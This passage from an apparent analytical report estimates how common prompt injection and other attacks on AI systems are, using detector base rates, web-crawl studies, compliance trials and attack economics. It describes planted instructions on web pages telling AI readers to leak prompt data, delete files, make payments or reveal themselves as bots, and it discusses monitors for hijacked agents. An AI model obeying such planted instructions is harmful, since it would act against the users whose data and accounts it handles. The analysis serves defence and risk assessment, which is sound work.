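A = P × Se + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp)

Solving this for P gives Rogan and Gladen's formula:

P = (A + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

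The formula works only if Se and Sp add up to more than 1, because otherwise the search is no better than flagging items at random.

Suppose a company scans 10,000 shared documents for hidden instructions and its tool flags 300, so A, the share flagged, is 0.03. In earlier tests, the tool detected 80 per cent of injections and correctly passed 98 per cent of clean documents.

P = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.0128

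The company should expect about 128 documents with injections. The tool caught about 103 of these and missed 25, and the other 197 flags were false alarms. If the company had reported all 300 flags as injections, its figure would have been more than twice this estimate.

That estimate depends heavily on the tested specificity. If the tool leaves 99 per cent of innocent documents unflagged, the formula gives 253 documents with injections. At 97 per cent it gives none, and at 96 per cent it gives minus 132, which is impossible and usually means that the specificity is higher than assumed. The company would do better to have someone read the 300 flagged documents than to debate the exact specificity.

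Both web studies relied on human review for the same reason. If the reviewers made almost no mistakes, specificity is practically 1, and the formula becomes A ÷ Se. For the pages in Common Crawl, A is 8.1 per million. The true prevalence would be about 16 per million if the phrase list caught half of all injections, and 81 per million if it caught a tenth.

We don't know which of these is closer. Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound. Their list could miss instructions that are disguised, indirect or in other languages, and their software did not check images. A site could also show an injection only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a clean page. trackr.live cites an analysis by Unit 42 in which 85 per cent of the jailbreak framing relied on social engineering, such as a fake security notice, instead of a direct command to override instructions. Unit 42's sample was not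 random, and an attacker can combine both methods, but the finding suggests that a search built largely around override commands could miss many injections.

Even the lower bound depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If 1,200 of the 9,676 confirmed pages were mistakes, the bound would fall from 8 to 7 per million. The team cross-validated 200 randomly chosen entries from each reviewer to check consistency, but all of these were search matches, so the check could not reveal anything the search had missed.

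To estimate the search's sensitivity, one can collect injections that other people found without this phrase list and count how many contain one of the phrases. If 30 out of 50 did, sensitivity would be about 60 per cent, with a wide margin of error. This is far easier than reading a random sample of unflagged pages. If the search missed another 8 pages per million, someone would have to read 1.25 million pages to find about ten of them.

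### Why false positives swamp a rare attack

Suppose a detector catches every injection and wrongly flags one clean page in a thousand. Over 1.2 billion pages, it would produce about 1.2 million false alarms and, at the rate in Common Crawl, fewer than 10,000 real cases, so more than 99 per cent of its alerts would be wrong.

The correction formula cannot make this count reliable. The detector would flag 0.1008 per cent of pages, and subtracting a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent leaves the correct 8 per million. If the analyst believed the rate was 0.101 per cent, the estimate would be minus 2 per million, and at 0.099 per cent it would be 18 per million. Hardly any test of a detector is large enough to distinguish between those three rates.

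Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search was much more specific than this imaginary detector. Reviewers rejected 10,674 of the 20,350 pages it matched, so it wrongly flagged about 9 pages per million. More than half of the matches were still false alarms, because real injections were slightly rarer than that.

The same problem occurs when attacks are less rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested tools that monitor AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control. One tool flagged 84.7 per cent of attacked runs and 22.1 per cent of runs without an attack. If 2 per cent of runs are attacks, 10,000 runs include 200 attacks, and the tool catches about 169 of them. It also flags about 2,166 of the other 9,800 runs, so only about 7 per cent of its alerts are real.

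Another detector had 12.2 false alerts for every real one at the same attack rate. If one run in a thousand were an attack, only 0.4 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Yet it scored 0.879 on AUROC, a common measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, so a buyer can learn little from it about how many false alarms to expect. Ignoring how common attacks are is an example of what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) discusses the same error in datasets built with a detector, where false positives can contaminate the data unnoticed.

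The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases, or negatives, the tester uses. At an attack rate of 2 per cent, 11.7 per cent of alerts from the detector with 12.2 false alerts per real one were correct when all the negatives were ordinary runs. The share fell to 3.9 per cent when all of them were "hard" negatives, which the detector flags more often.

On the web, the hard negatives, meaning harmless pages that a detector is likely to flag, are security tutorials that quote attacks in order to explain them. A detector's tests may never have included one. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, took harmless examples from four public collections of chatbot prompts, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase them, and added others built from templates. Such examples can show whether a detector would annoy chatbot users with false alarms. But an analyst who used the resulting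 false-positive rate to correct a count of web pages would probably get a prevalence far too high, because the web contains many pages that quote attacks to explain them.

### What the injections were for

Khodayari and colleagues pooled the prompts from all three sources and sorted them by purpose, so the shares below describe their collection rather than the web as a whole.

| Purpose | Injections | Share of 15,387 | Hosts |
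|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Manipulating reputations | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one prompt can have several purposes. The team counts disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two often go together. The host counts for the two add up to 3,659 in a collection of 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 hosts (79 per cent) must have both. One typical notice tells the AI to return random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. Its author presumably wrote both parts for the same reason, to make AI companies leave the site alone.

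Another defensive use is identifying bots. One job advertisement includes an instruction for AI assistants to begin the application with "I AM A BOT", which lets the employer spot automated applicants. A smaller group of prompts is meant to make the AI reveal itself by contacting a particular web address.

Few of the requests are clearly dangerous. Besides the 13 attempts to obtain data, 157 prompts contain commands such as deleting a database or all the files on a machine. Together they appeared on at most 151 pages. Even if all those pages came from Common Crawl, that would be about one page in 8 million. Some of the requests look like jokes, such as one of the 13 that asks the AI to email its prompt data to an address along with a limerick about cheese.

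An injection's origin is not a reliable guide to intent. In Common Crawl, 81 per cent of the injections were in content controlled by the site's operator, and most operators are unlikely to be criminals. But the label records only where the text was, and according to trackr.live, an intruder, a plugin or an advertising script can also add text to those parts of a site.

Hidden text does not prove bad intent. At least 87 per cent of the injections were invisible to human visitors, most of them because they were in headers, comments or other parts of a page that browsers do not display. An attacker would hide an instruction there, but so would a site owner who wants to address AI crawlers without bothering human readers. Hidden text is still a good reason to look more closely, particularly when someone has matched its colour to the background.

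Where an injection is hidden also affects whether a search finds it. Google describes searching pages' HTML code and the plain text extracted from them, but does not mention headers. If it did not search headers, it would have missed the injections placed there, which made up 45 per cent of the Common Crawl cases in the other study.

### How long the injections last

A snapshot counts the injections present at one moment, not those added during a month. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93 per cent of pages already had an injection three months earlier, 77 per cent six months earlier and 66 per cent a year earlier.

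Those figures make injections look more durable than they are, because a snapshot is more likely to catch the ones that last. An instruction that stays online for two years can appear in about 24 monthly snapshots, whereas one that stays online for a week will usually appear in none. When the team revisited pages with injections in ordinary HTML elements in January 2026, about three months after the crawl, 34 per cent of the prompts had disappeared, partly because job advertisements had expired. This result covers a different set of pages from the earlier figures, so the two are not exactly comparable.

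Both calculations would probably miss an attacker who puts up a page for two days and sends the link to chosen victims. The page rate from Common Crawl is therefore much better evidence about notices that stay up on websites than about short campaigns.

### Whether the models obey

An injection does nothing if the model ignores it. To find out how often real injections work, Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 different prompts from their collection, each with one of the pages it came from. They gave these pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary each time, for a total of 5,200 trials. Someone read every answer to check whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

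| Format given to the model | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Overall, the models obeyed in 81 trials, or 1.6 per cent. The small models were the most vulnerable and obeyed in 8 per cent of trials with plain text. The likely reason is that converting a page to plain text removes the HTML that shows an instruction was hidden, such as comment tags or a font size of zero.

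Raw responses appear safe partly because they were often too long for the model, which then produced nothing useful. Excluding the failed trials raises the rate for raw responses only to about 0.3 per cent, so the ranking stays the same. But small models had the most trouble with long inputs and were also the most likely to obey, so the true difference between formats may be smaller.

In six trials, the model warned about the injected instruction and then followed it, for example by switching to German.

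Multiplying the two main results gives a rough guess at best. With 8 affected pages per million and 3.9 per cent compliance, about one page in 3 million would manipulate an assistant that reads plain text. But the trials gave every distinct prompt the same weight, so the most common template, with 3,504 injections, counted no more than one that appeared once. A few templates dominate the affected pages in Common Crawl, so the true figure would be much lower if models always ignore those templates, and higher if models follow them unusually often.

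The trials also tested only summarisation. The models had no email to leak or files to delete, so a model that followed an attack's instructions usually just gave a strange answer. An agent with tools might be less susceptible because its developer added safeguards, or it might do more damage over a longer task. Khodayari and colleagues say that susceptibility in other settings could be higher or lower.

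### "Widespread" and "low sophistication"

The two studies' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. Khodayari and colleagues counted every instruction aimed at an AI reader, regardless of author or purpose. They found thousands, on hundreds of unrelated sites in Common Crawl alone, and many had been there for a year. Google wanted to know whether malicious actors were using the attack, so it separated instructions meant for theft or destruction from those meant as jokes, promotion or deterrence. In both collections, the group of dangerous instructions was small and its methods were crude.

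A threat analyst would therefore not count most of the instances that make the practice "widespread" as attacks. For example, an owner who writes "do not train on this content" on their own website is not attacking anyone. "Widespread" is fair if it means that many unrelated site owners do this, but since the rate is one page in 124,000, the word would mislead a manager who took it to mean that employees' assistants encounter injections all the time.

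Instructions to AI readers meet two of the criteria for widespread use, unrelated actors and recurrence, but neither study identifies a victim. For data theft through public web pages, the evidence supports first use at most, because some of the few known attempts were probably experiments or jokes. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that in-page injection is "not yet a dominant threat".

The finding of "low sophistication" is also limited, because both teams searched for known phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of injections try to override the model's task directly, but that figure is high partly because their search phrases were largely meant to find such commands. Google acknowledges that its search might miss unusual wording. The searches do show that crude attacks exist, but they are poorly suited to ruling out sophisticated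 ones.

### Counts from other places

Security companies have published more alarming examples, usually without saying how many pages they checked. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that Forcepoint published findings in the same week as Google. According to trackr.live, Forcepoint documented ten live injections, including one with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. These examples show that someone has tried to make agents spend money, but not how common such pages are. Nobody has confirmed that an agent paid.

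Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, classified 13,799 of 137,014 items from Moltbook as prompt injections. That is 10 per cent, more than 12,000 times the page rate in Common Crawl, but the difference has little to do with how dangerous the web is. Moltbook is a social platform where AI agents post and reply to each other, so almost any post that tells its reader what to do might qualify, and a single active account can write thousands of them.

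Keane gives a rate of 18.85 per cent for an earlier, smaller collection, and attributes the difference between the two collections' rates to a single agent. But the counts for the earlier collection are 4,209 injections in 47,735 items, which is 8.8 per cent. Either one of these numbers is wrong or the percentage refers to a different total. The rate fell by almost half between the two collections if the earlier rate was 18.85 per cent, but rose slightly if it was 8.8 per cent.

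Ordinary social media remains the largest gap. Google says people have observed injections there and that it will cover them in a separate study, which it does not seem to have published yet. A prevalence figure for social media would need its own denominator, and the number of posts would be a poor choice if a few accounts wrote most of them.

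## Reasoning from demonstrations to exploitation rates

Nobody has a prevalence figure for most attacks on AI systems. An analyst usually has only a paper reporting that an attack worked in, say, 80 per cent of trials. The analyst can infer little about the risk to a company from that number alone, because the researchers made every attempt themselves and arranged for each one to reach its target.

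### The conditions behind an exploitation rate

A laboratory success rate is the chance that an attack succeeds once somebody has tried it under the conditions of the test. An exploitation rate is the number of attacks on real targets per exposed system in a given time. It also depends on how many attackers choose the method and how often they use it. For an attack to do an attacker any good, it must then reach a system, work there and bring in something worth having. We can write this as a product:

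Profitable attacks per exposed system per year = (A × n ÷ X) × D × S × M

- **A** is the number of attackers who choose the method.
- **n** is the number of attempts each of them makes in a year.
- **X** is the number of exposed systems.
- **D** is the share of attempts that reach an AI system able to act on them.
- **S** is the share of those deliveries that succeed.
- **M** is the share of successes that pay.

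The part in brackets is the exploitation rate. A laboratory test estimates only S.

Suppose 100,000 companies run the same kind of assistant. Five attackers use an elaborate attack that succeeds in 80 per cent of the attempts that reach an assistant, and each makes 1,000 attempts a year. Another 200 attackers use a crude attack that succeeds in 2 per cent of the attempts that reach an assistant, but they have automated it and each makes 100,000 attempts a year. For both attacks, 10 per cent of attempts reach an assistant and 5 per cent of successes earn the attacker money.

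- The elaborate attack gives 5,000 attempts, 500 deliveries, 400 successes and 20 profitable attacks.
- The crude attack gives 20 million attempts, 2 million deliveries, 40,000 successes and 2,000 profitable attacks.

The crude attack looks 40 times weaker in the laboratory and does 100 times more damage.

Each term has to follow from the one before it. If researchers measured success on short, clean documents, their figure is not the right S for an assistant that reads long email threads. The terms also affect each other. A low M eventually reduces A, because attackers will move on once they find that successes rarely pay.

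Errors in the terms also multiply, so if four terms could each be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 when all the errors point the same way. If the errors are independent, a factor of about nine is more typical. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding which term matters most than for producing a number to publish.

### An agent that reads random pages

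Khodayari and colleagues roughly measured two of the terms for hidden instructions on public web pages. They found injections on about 8 pages per million, and models followed them in 0.2 to 3.9 per cent of trials, depending on the format. We can take 1 per cent as a round figure.

An agent that reads 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day has a 1 − (1 − 0.0000081)^1000, or about 0.8 per cent, chance of meeting at least one injected page. If it follows 1 per cent of the injections it meets, it has about a 0.008 per cent chance of following one on any given day, or 3 per cent over a year. A company with 1,000 such agents should expect one to follow an injection about every 12 days.

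Most of those incidents would be harmless, since most of the injections are jokes, notices to AI companies or attempts to spot bots. At most 151 pages in the collection asked for data or ordered something destructive. If we count only those, the yearly chance for one agent falls to about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,200. Both estimates are probably too low, because the phrase search missed some injections. If it caught only a tenth of the dangerous ones, the yearly chance of meeting one would be about 0.5 per cent.

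### When the attacker chooses the reader

The calculation assumes that the agent comes across the page by chance. An attacker who wants a particular company's data has no reason to plant an instruction on a random website and wait, because emailing the company is much easier. If the company's assistant reads all incoming mail, the instruction will almost certainly reach it.

With the same 1 per cent compliance, a single email then has a 1 per cent chance of success, over 120 times the daily figure for random pages. If each email's chance were independent, a hundred emails would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The chances are probably not independent, because an instruction that fails once will often fail again when slightly reworded. A hundred strange emails may also alert somebody. But the attacker can first test the message on a copy of the same assistant, so a careful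 attacker's success rate could be higher than the rate measured in the laboratory.

Most people still don't face an attacker of this kind. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of cybercrime, separates attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets from those that need effort for each one. Attackers who put in that effort reach far fewer people, so they need targets worth more than the average, which they can find only if wealth is visible and concentrated among a few people. The random-page figure is a fair starting point for an assistant that helps someone plan holidays, but a bad one for an assistant used by a finance director whose name and job title are on the company's website.

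### Attacks that do not pay

Most of the uncertainty is usually in A, the number of attackers who choose the method. Researchers have long tried to explain why so many attacks that work have so few users.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, start from a puzzle. Security advice traditionally assumes that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. Yet most of the two billion people then online ignored most of the advice, and estimates put the share who had an account hijacked each year below 5 per cent. The weakest-link argument imagines one attacker who studies one victim until something gives way. There are too few attackers for everyone to have one, so most criminals attack in bulk, and an attack in bulk has to pay on average:

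Expected profit = (1 − F) × (sum over all targets of p × G) − C

Here p is the chance that a given target falls for the attack, G is what the attacker would gain from that target, and C is the cost of the whole campaign. F is the chance that somebody else, such as the victim's bank, stops the theft afterwards.

Florêncio and Herley's best-known example is the person who uses a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1 per cent of customers do this, and that an attacker can automatically find the dog's name for 1 per cent of customers and the bank username for 1 per cent. Only one customer in a million meets all three conditions. If 100 attackers try this, they all break into the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account holds $100, each attacker earns an average of $1 for every million customers attacked. A dog's name is a terrible password, but Florêncio and Herley conclude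 that the people who use one mostly escape because too few others do the same to make the attack profitable.

The argument carries over to AI assistants fairly easily. An attacker who hides an instruction on a web page needs a visitor who uses an assistant, an assistant that obeys the instruction, and a connected account that holds something valuable. Developers also use different models and safeguards, so an instruction that works on one product may fail on the rest. A user with a badly protected assistant may be safe for now because few people use the same one. That protection would disappear if everyone adopted the same assistant with the same access to email and payments.

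Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, also considers the cost of finding victims. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and attackers need one success in 20 attempts, they need a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. Few signs separate the two groups that well. Even mammograms, after decades of development, are positive only about 14.5 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it.

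He writes that a set of signs which identifies worthwhile targets with 90 per cent certainty when such targets make up 1 per cent of the population gives only 0.09 per cent certainty when the targets make up one in 100,000. The correct figure is about 0.9 per cent, because he used an approximation of Bayes' theorem that works only when the resulting probabilities are small. This is ten times better for the attacker, but more than 99 out of 100 attempts would still be wasted.

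A thief who gets into an account must also get the money out. Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves depend on "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. The number of mules limits the business more than the number of stolen passwords does. A demonstration in which an assistant reveals a password covers only an early step in the theft.

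Both papers apply to criminals who want money from large numbers of people. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who want revenge or fame, who know the victim, or who pursue one target persistently, as intelligence services do. The argument doesn't cover the espionage group that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. It also doesn't cover companies that plant flattering instructions in an assistant's memory, because they pay almost nothing for each attempt and need no money mule. Given these economics, we would roughly expect such companies to use memory poisoning early, as they did.

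### Attackers who already have a method that works

An attack can be profitable and still go unused if attackers have something better. Many already have an exploit that works on enough machines, and they would gain only the difference in profit by switching to a new one.

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) expresses this idea mathematically. Developing an exploit has a large fixed upfront cost, so attackers put it off until the extra income covers that cost. The model predicts that attackers who aim at the mass market will mostly use only one vulnerability per software version and prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit.

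An invented example shows how the delay arises. Herley mentions a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines, or about 15 cents each. Suppose a million machines run a program, and an old exploit works on 60 per cent of them. A new exploit would work on 70 per cent but cost $50,000 to develop.

- The new exploit adds 100,000 machines, worth $15,000, so the attacker keeps the old one.
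- Two years later, updates have reduced the old exploit's reach to 20 per cent. The new one now adds 500,000 machines, worth $75,000, and the attacker develops it.

The vulnerability was just as exploitable in the first year as in the third, but anyone who looked for attacks in the first year would have found none and might have concluded that it was harmless.

An earlier version of the theory fitted the data reasonably well. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) analysed Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million real systems. One vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks on each software version, and an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it. The rate of new exploits depended on how quickly users updated the software, not on how long attackers had known about the vulnerability.

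These records are biased in favour of the theory because security products recognise attacks by signatures, which are patterns analysts have written for known attacks. A rare new exploit without a signature would go uncounted, so attackers may have been less work-averse than they seem. The data also predate today's AI products. The provider of a hosted assistant can update it for everybody at once, so there may be no old versions for attackers to keep exploiting for two years. This could push attackers to find new methods sooner, or make them give up because no method lasts long enough to be worth the work.

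Testing the theory properly requires knowing what attackers pay and earn. Allodi (2018) joined a prominent Russian cybercrime market under cover to observe attackers' decisions directly, because the economic factors behind them were still largely unquantified. No comparable study seems to exist for attacks on AI assistants.

### Gradients and guesswork

Machine-learning researchers have found the same gap between demonstrated attacks and attacks used in practice. Many attacks on classifiers, such as spam filters and malware detectors, rely on gradients. A gradient measures how the model's output would change with each small change in the input, so an attacker can use it to find the changes that would fool the model most efficiently. Calculating it normally requires access to the model's internals.

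Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use much simpler tactics. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they gave several kinds of evidence:

- They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients or a deliberately altered input of the kind researchers study.
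- A security company gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 on which its phishing detector had been uncertain. Most were simply unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found evasion tricks that people had known for decades.
- Facebook's spam detection consists of several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attackers who send large numbers of queries, and a spammer has to get past all of them.
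- In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise.

The contest result is relevant to the cost C. Researchers usually measure the cost of an attack in queries, and by that measure the winners were almost twice as efficient. An attacker who pays people by the hour might prefer the team that finished earliest. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

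Their evidence is weaker than the title implies, and they admit on one of the last slides that they "cannot prove it (yet)." The phishing company supplied pages on which the detector was uncertain. An attacker who had used gradients successfully would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so that page would not have been in the sample. The incident database would probably miss such a page too, because no journalist would notice it.

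Later papers have repeated the claim without adding much to it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect intrusions in network traffic, cites Apruzzese for the lack of concrete evidence. It also gives a practical reason to expect little use: outsiders cannot see the gradients of a company's intrusion detector, and the detector is not built to answer their queries.

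Attackers could also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, which takes more guesses but no access to the model. How the attacker found the change hardly matters for a threat assessment. An analyst who assumes that evasion requires gradients would overlook the spammers and phishers who get past classifiers every day.

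### If AI makes the work cheap

These arguments all depend on attackers' costs, and most of the figures behind them date from before AI agents could do an attacker's work. Sophos found that the agents in its May 2026 case had cut malware testing from weeks by hand to days, and it notes that falling prices for running models change the economics for both attackers and defenders.

Lower costs would undermine the work-averse model first. If agents could develop the new exploit in the earlier example for $10,000 instead of $50,000, the extra $15,000 would justify developing it in the first year. The two-year delay would disappear even though the vulnerability was the same.

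Cheap labour also helps with attacks that need effort for each target. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $1,000 and a person spends $20 worth of time on each target. The fraudster needs one success in 50 to break even. If an agent does the same work for $1, one in 1,000 is enough. If one potential target in 10,000 is worthwhile, the visible signs used to choose victims would have to be about 200 times more common among worthwhile targets than among the rest when a person does the work. With an agent, about 10 times would be enough, which even a mediocre selection method could manage.

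AI does not make every part of an attack easier. It does not recruit money mules as fast as it writes emails, and it does not stop banks from reversing transfers. If more attackers go after the same victims, each attacker earns less. AI also makes old methods cheaper, so an attacker who can send better phishing emails for almost nothing has even less reason to experiment with prompt injection. Even the attacker in the Sophos case ended up deploying ransomware, which is an old and profitable business.

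So far Sophos has seen much more evidence of faster attacks than of new kinds of attack, though it expects this may change. The economic arguments still explain why an attack may go unused, but they are a poor reason to assume it will stay unused. An analyst who relies on them should repeat the calculation whenever the cost of running an agent falls substantially.

### Starting from past vulnerabilities

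An analyst can start from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases with known outcomes, instead of estimating every term. Software vulnerabilities are the obvious choice because there are so many of them. In 2024 the Cyentia Institute, a research company that works with data from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), reported that about 6 per cent of published CVEs had any recorded exploitation.

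EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes the scores and updates them daily. The system works in three steps:

1. It collects facts about each CVE, such as its age, the product, the type of flaw, and whether exploit code is public.
2. It compares these facts with records of actual exploitation attempts from security companies and other partners. A machine-learning model learns which combinations tended to precede attacks.
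3. It applies the model to every published CVE and produces a probability between 0 and 1.

If the scores are accurate, then over the next 30 days attackers will try to exploit about ten of every 100 CVEs that score 10 per cent. The score covers attempts anywhere the partners can see, so it does not give the chance that a particular company will be attacked. It also does not predict how many attacks there will be or whether they will work. The 6 per cent figure covers each CVE's whole history, so it is not directly comparable with a 30-day score.

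The share also varies within the class, because attackers exploit flaws with public exploit code more often than flaws without it. A demonstration nearly always comes with code, so 6 per cent is probably too low a starting point for a software flaw that researchers have shown to be exploitable.

### Expel's 4.2 per cent

In August 2026 Expel, a company that monitors customers' systems for intrusions, reported that it had tracked more than 1,250 CVEs in 50 AI vendors' products and concluded that "actual AI exploitation risk is only at 4.2%". These CVEs seem to be the reference class an analyst would want, and the figure is close to the 6 per cent for all software.

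Expel's closing table lists 1,250 tracked CVEs, 33 of them with evidence of exploitation, and gives the rate as 4.2 per cent. But 33 out of 1,250 is 2.6 per cent. The 4.2 figure seems to come from a different table, which covers only ten products with 770 CVEs in total, since 33 out of 770 is 4.3 per cent, or 4.2 if truncated. Some totals also differ between the table and the text. LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, has 82 CVEs in one and 55 in the other.

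The count of 33 exploited CVEs is a bigger problem. Nine of the ten products have exactly three each, and Langflow has six. The post describes the same number of CVEs in detail under each product, as the "top three" or "top six". Attackers are unlikely to have exploited exactly three flaws in each of nine products, including Claude's tools, Ollama and n8n, so Expel probably counted the CVEs it had chosen to describe. If it had described five for each of those nine products, the same method would have given an exploitation rate of 6.6 per cent.

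Many of the 33 flaws on Expel's list also lack evidence of an attack. Expel accepts proofs of concept and EPSS scores as "exploit evidence". For one flaw in Gradio, a library for building web interfaces, it cites a known proof of concept and an EPSS score of 85 per cent. For one flaw in Claude Code, it links to a demonstration, and it lists another with an EPSS score of just 0.97 per cent.

The 33 EPSS scores add up to about 15, which implies exploitation attempts against roughly 15 of the 33 CVEs in the following month. Nineteen of the 33 have scores below 50 per cent. The three flaws in OpenClaw have scores of 8.0, 4.8 and 2.4 per cent. If these scores are accurate and attempts against each flaw are independent, there is an 85 per cent chance that nobody will try to exploit any of the three in that month.

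An EPSS score is a forecast, so it does not show whether a flaw has already been exploited. CVE-2026-9198, a Langflow flaw that CISA lists as exploited, scored only 17 per cent. An analyst who counts high scores as evidence of past exploitation and then compares the resulting figure with EPSS is partly comparing EPSS with itself.

The range changes if we count only vulnerabilities listed in CISA's KEV catalogue, which is stricter evidence. Expel lists 11 AI-related entries in the catalogue. Nine of these are among the 33, or 1.2 per cent of the 770. Eight of the nine are in Langflow and LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to different models. The ninth is in Trivy, a security scanner that Expel includes under LiteLLM.

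| Evidence | Exploited | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expel's own count, ten products | 33 | 770 | 4.3% |
| Expel's list of KEV entries, same products | 9 | 770 | 1.2% |
| KEV entries for Langflow alone | 6 | 121 | 5.0% |
| VulnCheck's list for Langflow alone | 12 | 121 | 9.9% |

CISA's list is incomplete, as the two Langflow rows show, so 1.2 per cent is too low. Expel's 11 entries also omit the disputed Ray flaw that Oligo saw attackers use. Many of the AI-related CVEs are also recent, so attackers have had less time to exploit them than the older flaws behind the 6 per cent.

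The 4.2 per cent figure may be close to the truth, but only by luck. The difference between products is more useful. Based on these lists, the starting estimate for a new flaw in Langflow should be much higher than for one in most of the other products.

### Hours for some attacks, years for others

A reference class can also show how quickly exploitation tends to follow disclosure. In the best-known cases involving AI products, it followed very quickly. Sysdig reported that attacks on one Langflow flaw began about 20 hours after disclosure. Sophos says attackers exploited a LiteLLM flaw within 36 hours and targeted databases containing keys for AI services.

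| Attack | Start of the delay | First reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection in Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Disclosure | About 20 hours later |
| Database attack on LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | Disclosure | Within 36 hours |
| Flaw in Ivanti Sentry, CVE-2026-10520 | Publication of a proof of concept | Within 24 hours |
| Authentication flaw in Langflow | Publication of attack code in January | April, about three months later |
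| Spectre | Publication in 2018 | None known by 2025 |
| Data theft through hidden instructions on web pages | Research published in early 2023 | A few crude attempts by early 2026 |

Ivanti Sentry is a gateway for mobile devices and is unrelated to AI, so the speed of the first two cases is not unique to AI products. Sophos takes the LiteLLM figure from Sysdig, which sells cloud security, so the first two cases also count as one source for many purposes.

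Fast cases are also more likely to make the news. Suppose attackers exploit six out of 100 flaws, three of them within two days. Half of all exploited flaws were then exploited within two days, but a company that had just learned of a new flaw would face only a 3 per cent chance of exploitation in that time. An average delay leaves out the flaws that nobody has exploited, because they have no delay to measure.

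The dates also need care. Expel says CISA added CVE-2026-9198 to its KEV catalogue on 5 August 2026, while other accounts give 4 August. A day's difference hardly matters when the delay is three months, but the whole delay for the fastest Langflow flaw was 20 hours. Expel gives a KEV date of 25 March 2026 for that flaw, so an analyst who mistook the listing date for the date of the first attack would overstate the delay several times over.

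The work-averse model predicts a long delay only when an exploit takes a lot of work to develop, so a delay of 20 hours for the Langflow flaw does not contradict it. Expel describes the flaw as an authentication gap, in which the server runs code without checking who is asking. An exploit for such a flaw is easy to write, the targets are easy to find by scanning, and a compromised server offers computing power and keys that attackers already know how to sell. Hidden instructions on web pages have none of these advantages, which may explain why attackers have made little use of them in three years better than any shortage of skill does.

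### Whether software flaws are a fair comparison

Langflow and LiteLLM are AI products, but most of their exploited flaws are ordinary software flaws. An attacker who breaks into a Langflow server through a missing login check doesn't need to fool a model. Past attacks on other web servers are therefore a good guide to attacks on Langflow but not to prompt injection, even though both appear in headlines as "attacks on AI".

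Prompt injection differs from software exploits in three ways that matter for an estimate. Its results vary more, because a model may follow an instruction once and ignore it the next time, while a software exploit usually does the same thing every time. It takes effect only when an assistant reads the hidden instruction, whereas an attacker can send an exploit straight to a server. And a successful injection may look like normal work, while security products can recognise many software exploits in network traffic. The first two differences suggest that prompt injection is less common than attacks on servers. The third means that even if it were equally common, the records would contain fewer cases.

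The units differ too, because a CVE describes one flaw in one product, while an attack class may include hundreds of flaws. Applying the 6 per cent figure to indirect prompt injection as a whole would treat a class of attacks as a single flaw. If each of 50 related flaws had an independent 6 per cent chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers would exploit at least one would be 95 per cent.

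A closer reference class would be earlier types of attack on machine-learning models, such as altered inputs, poisoned training data, model copying and indirect prompt injection. Their record supports a low starting estimate of exploitation for elaborate methods and a much higher one for simple methods with an obvious payoff. But this class has perhaps half a dozen members, so reclassifying one would change the share counted as exploited by about 17 percentage points. Most of these attacks are also hard to detect, so some that appear unexploited may have been used without anyone noticing.

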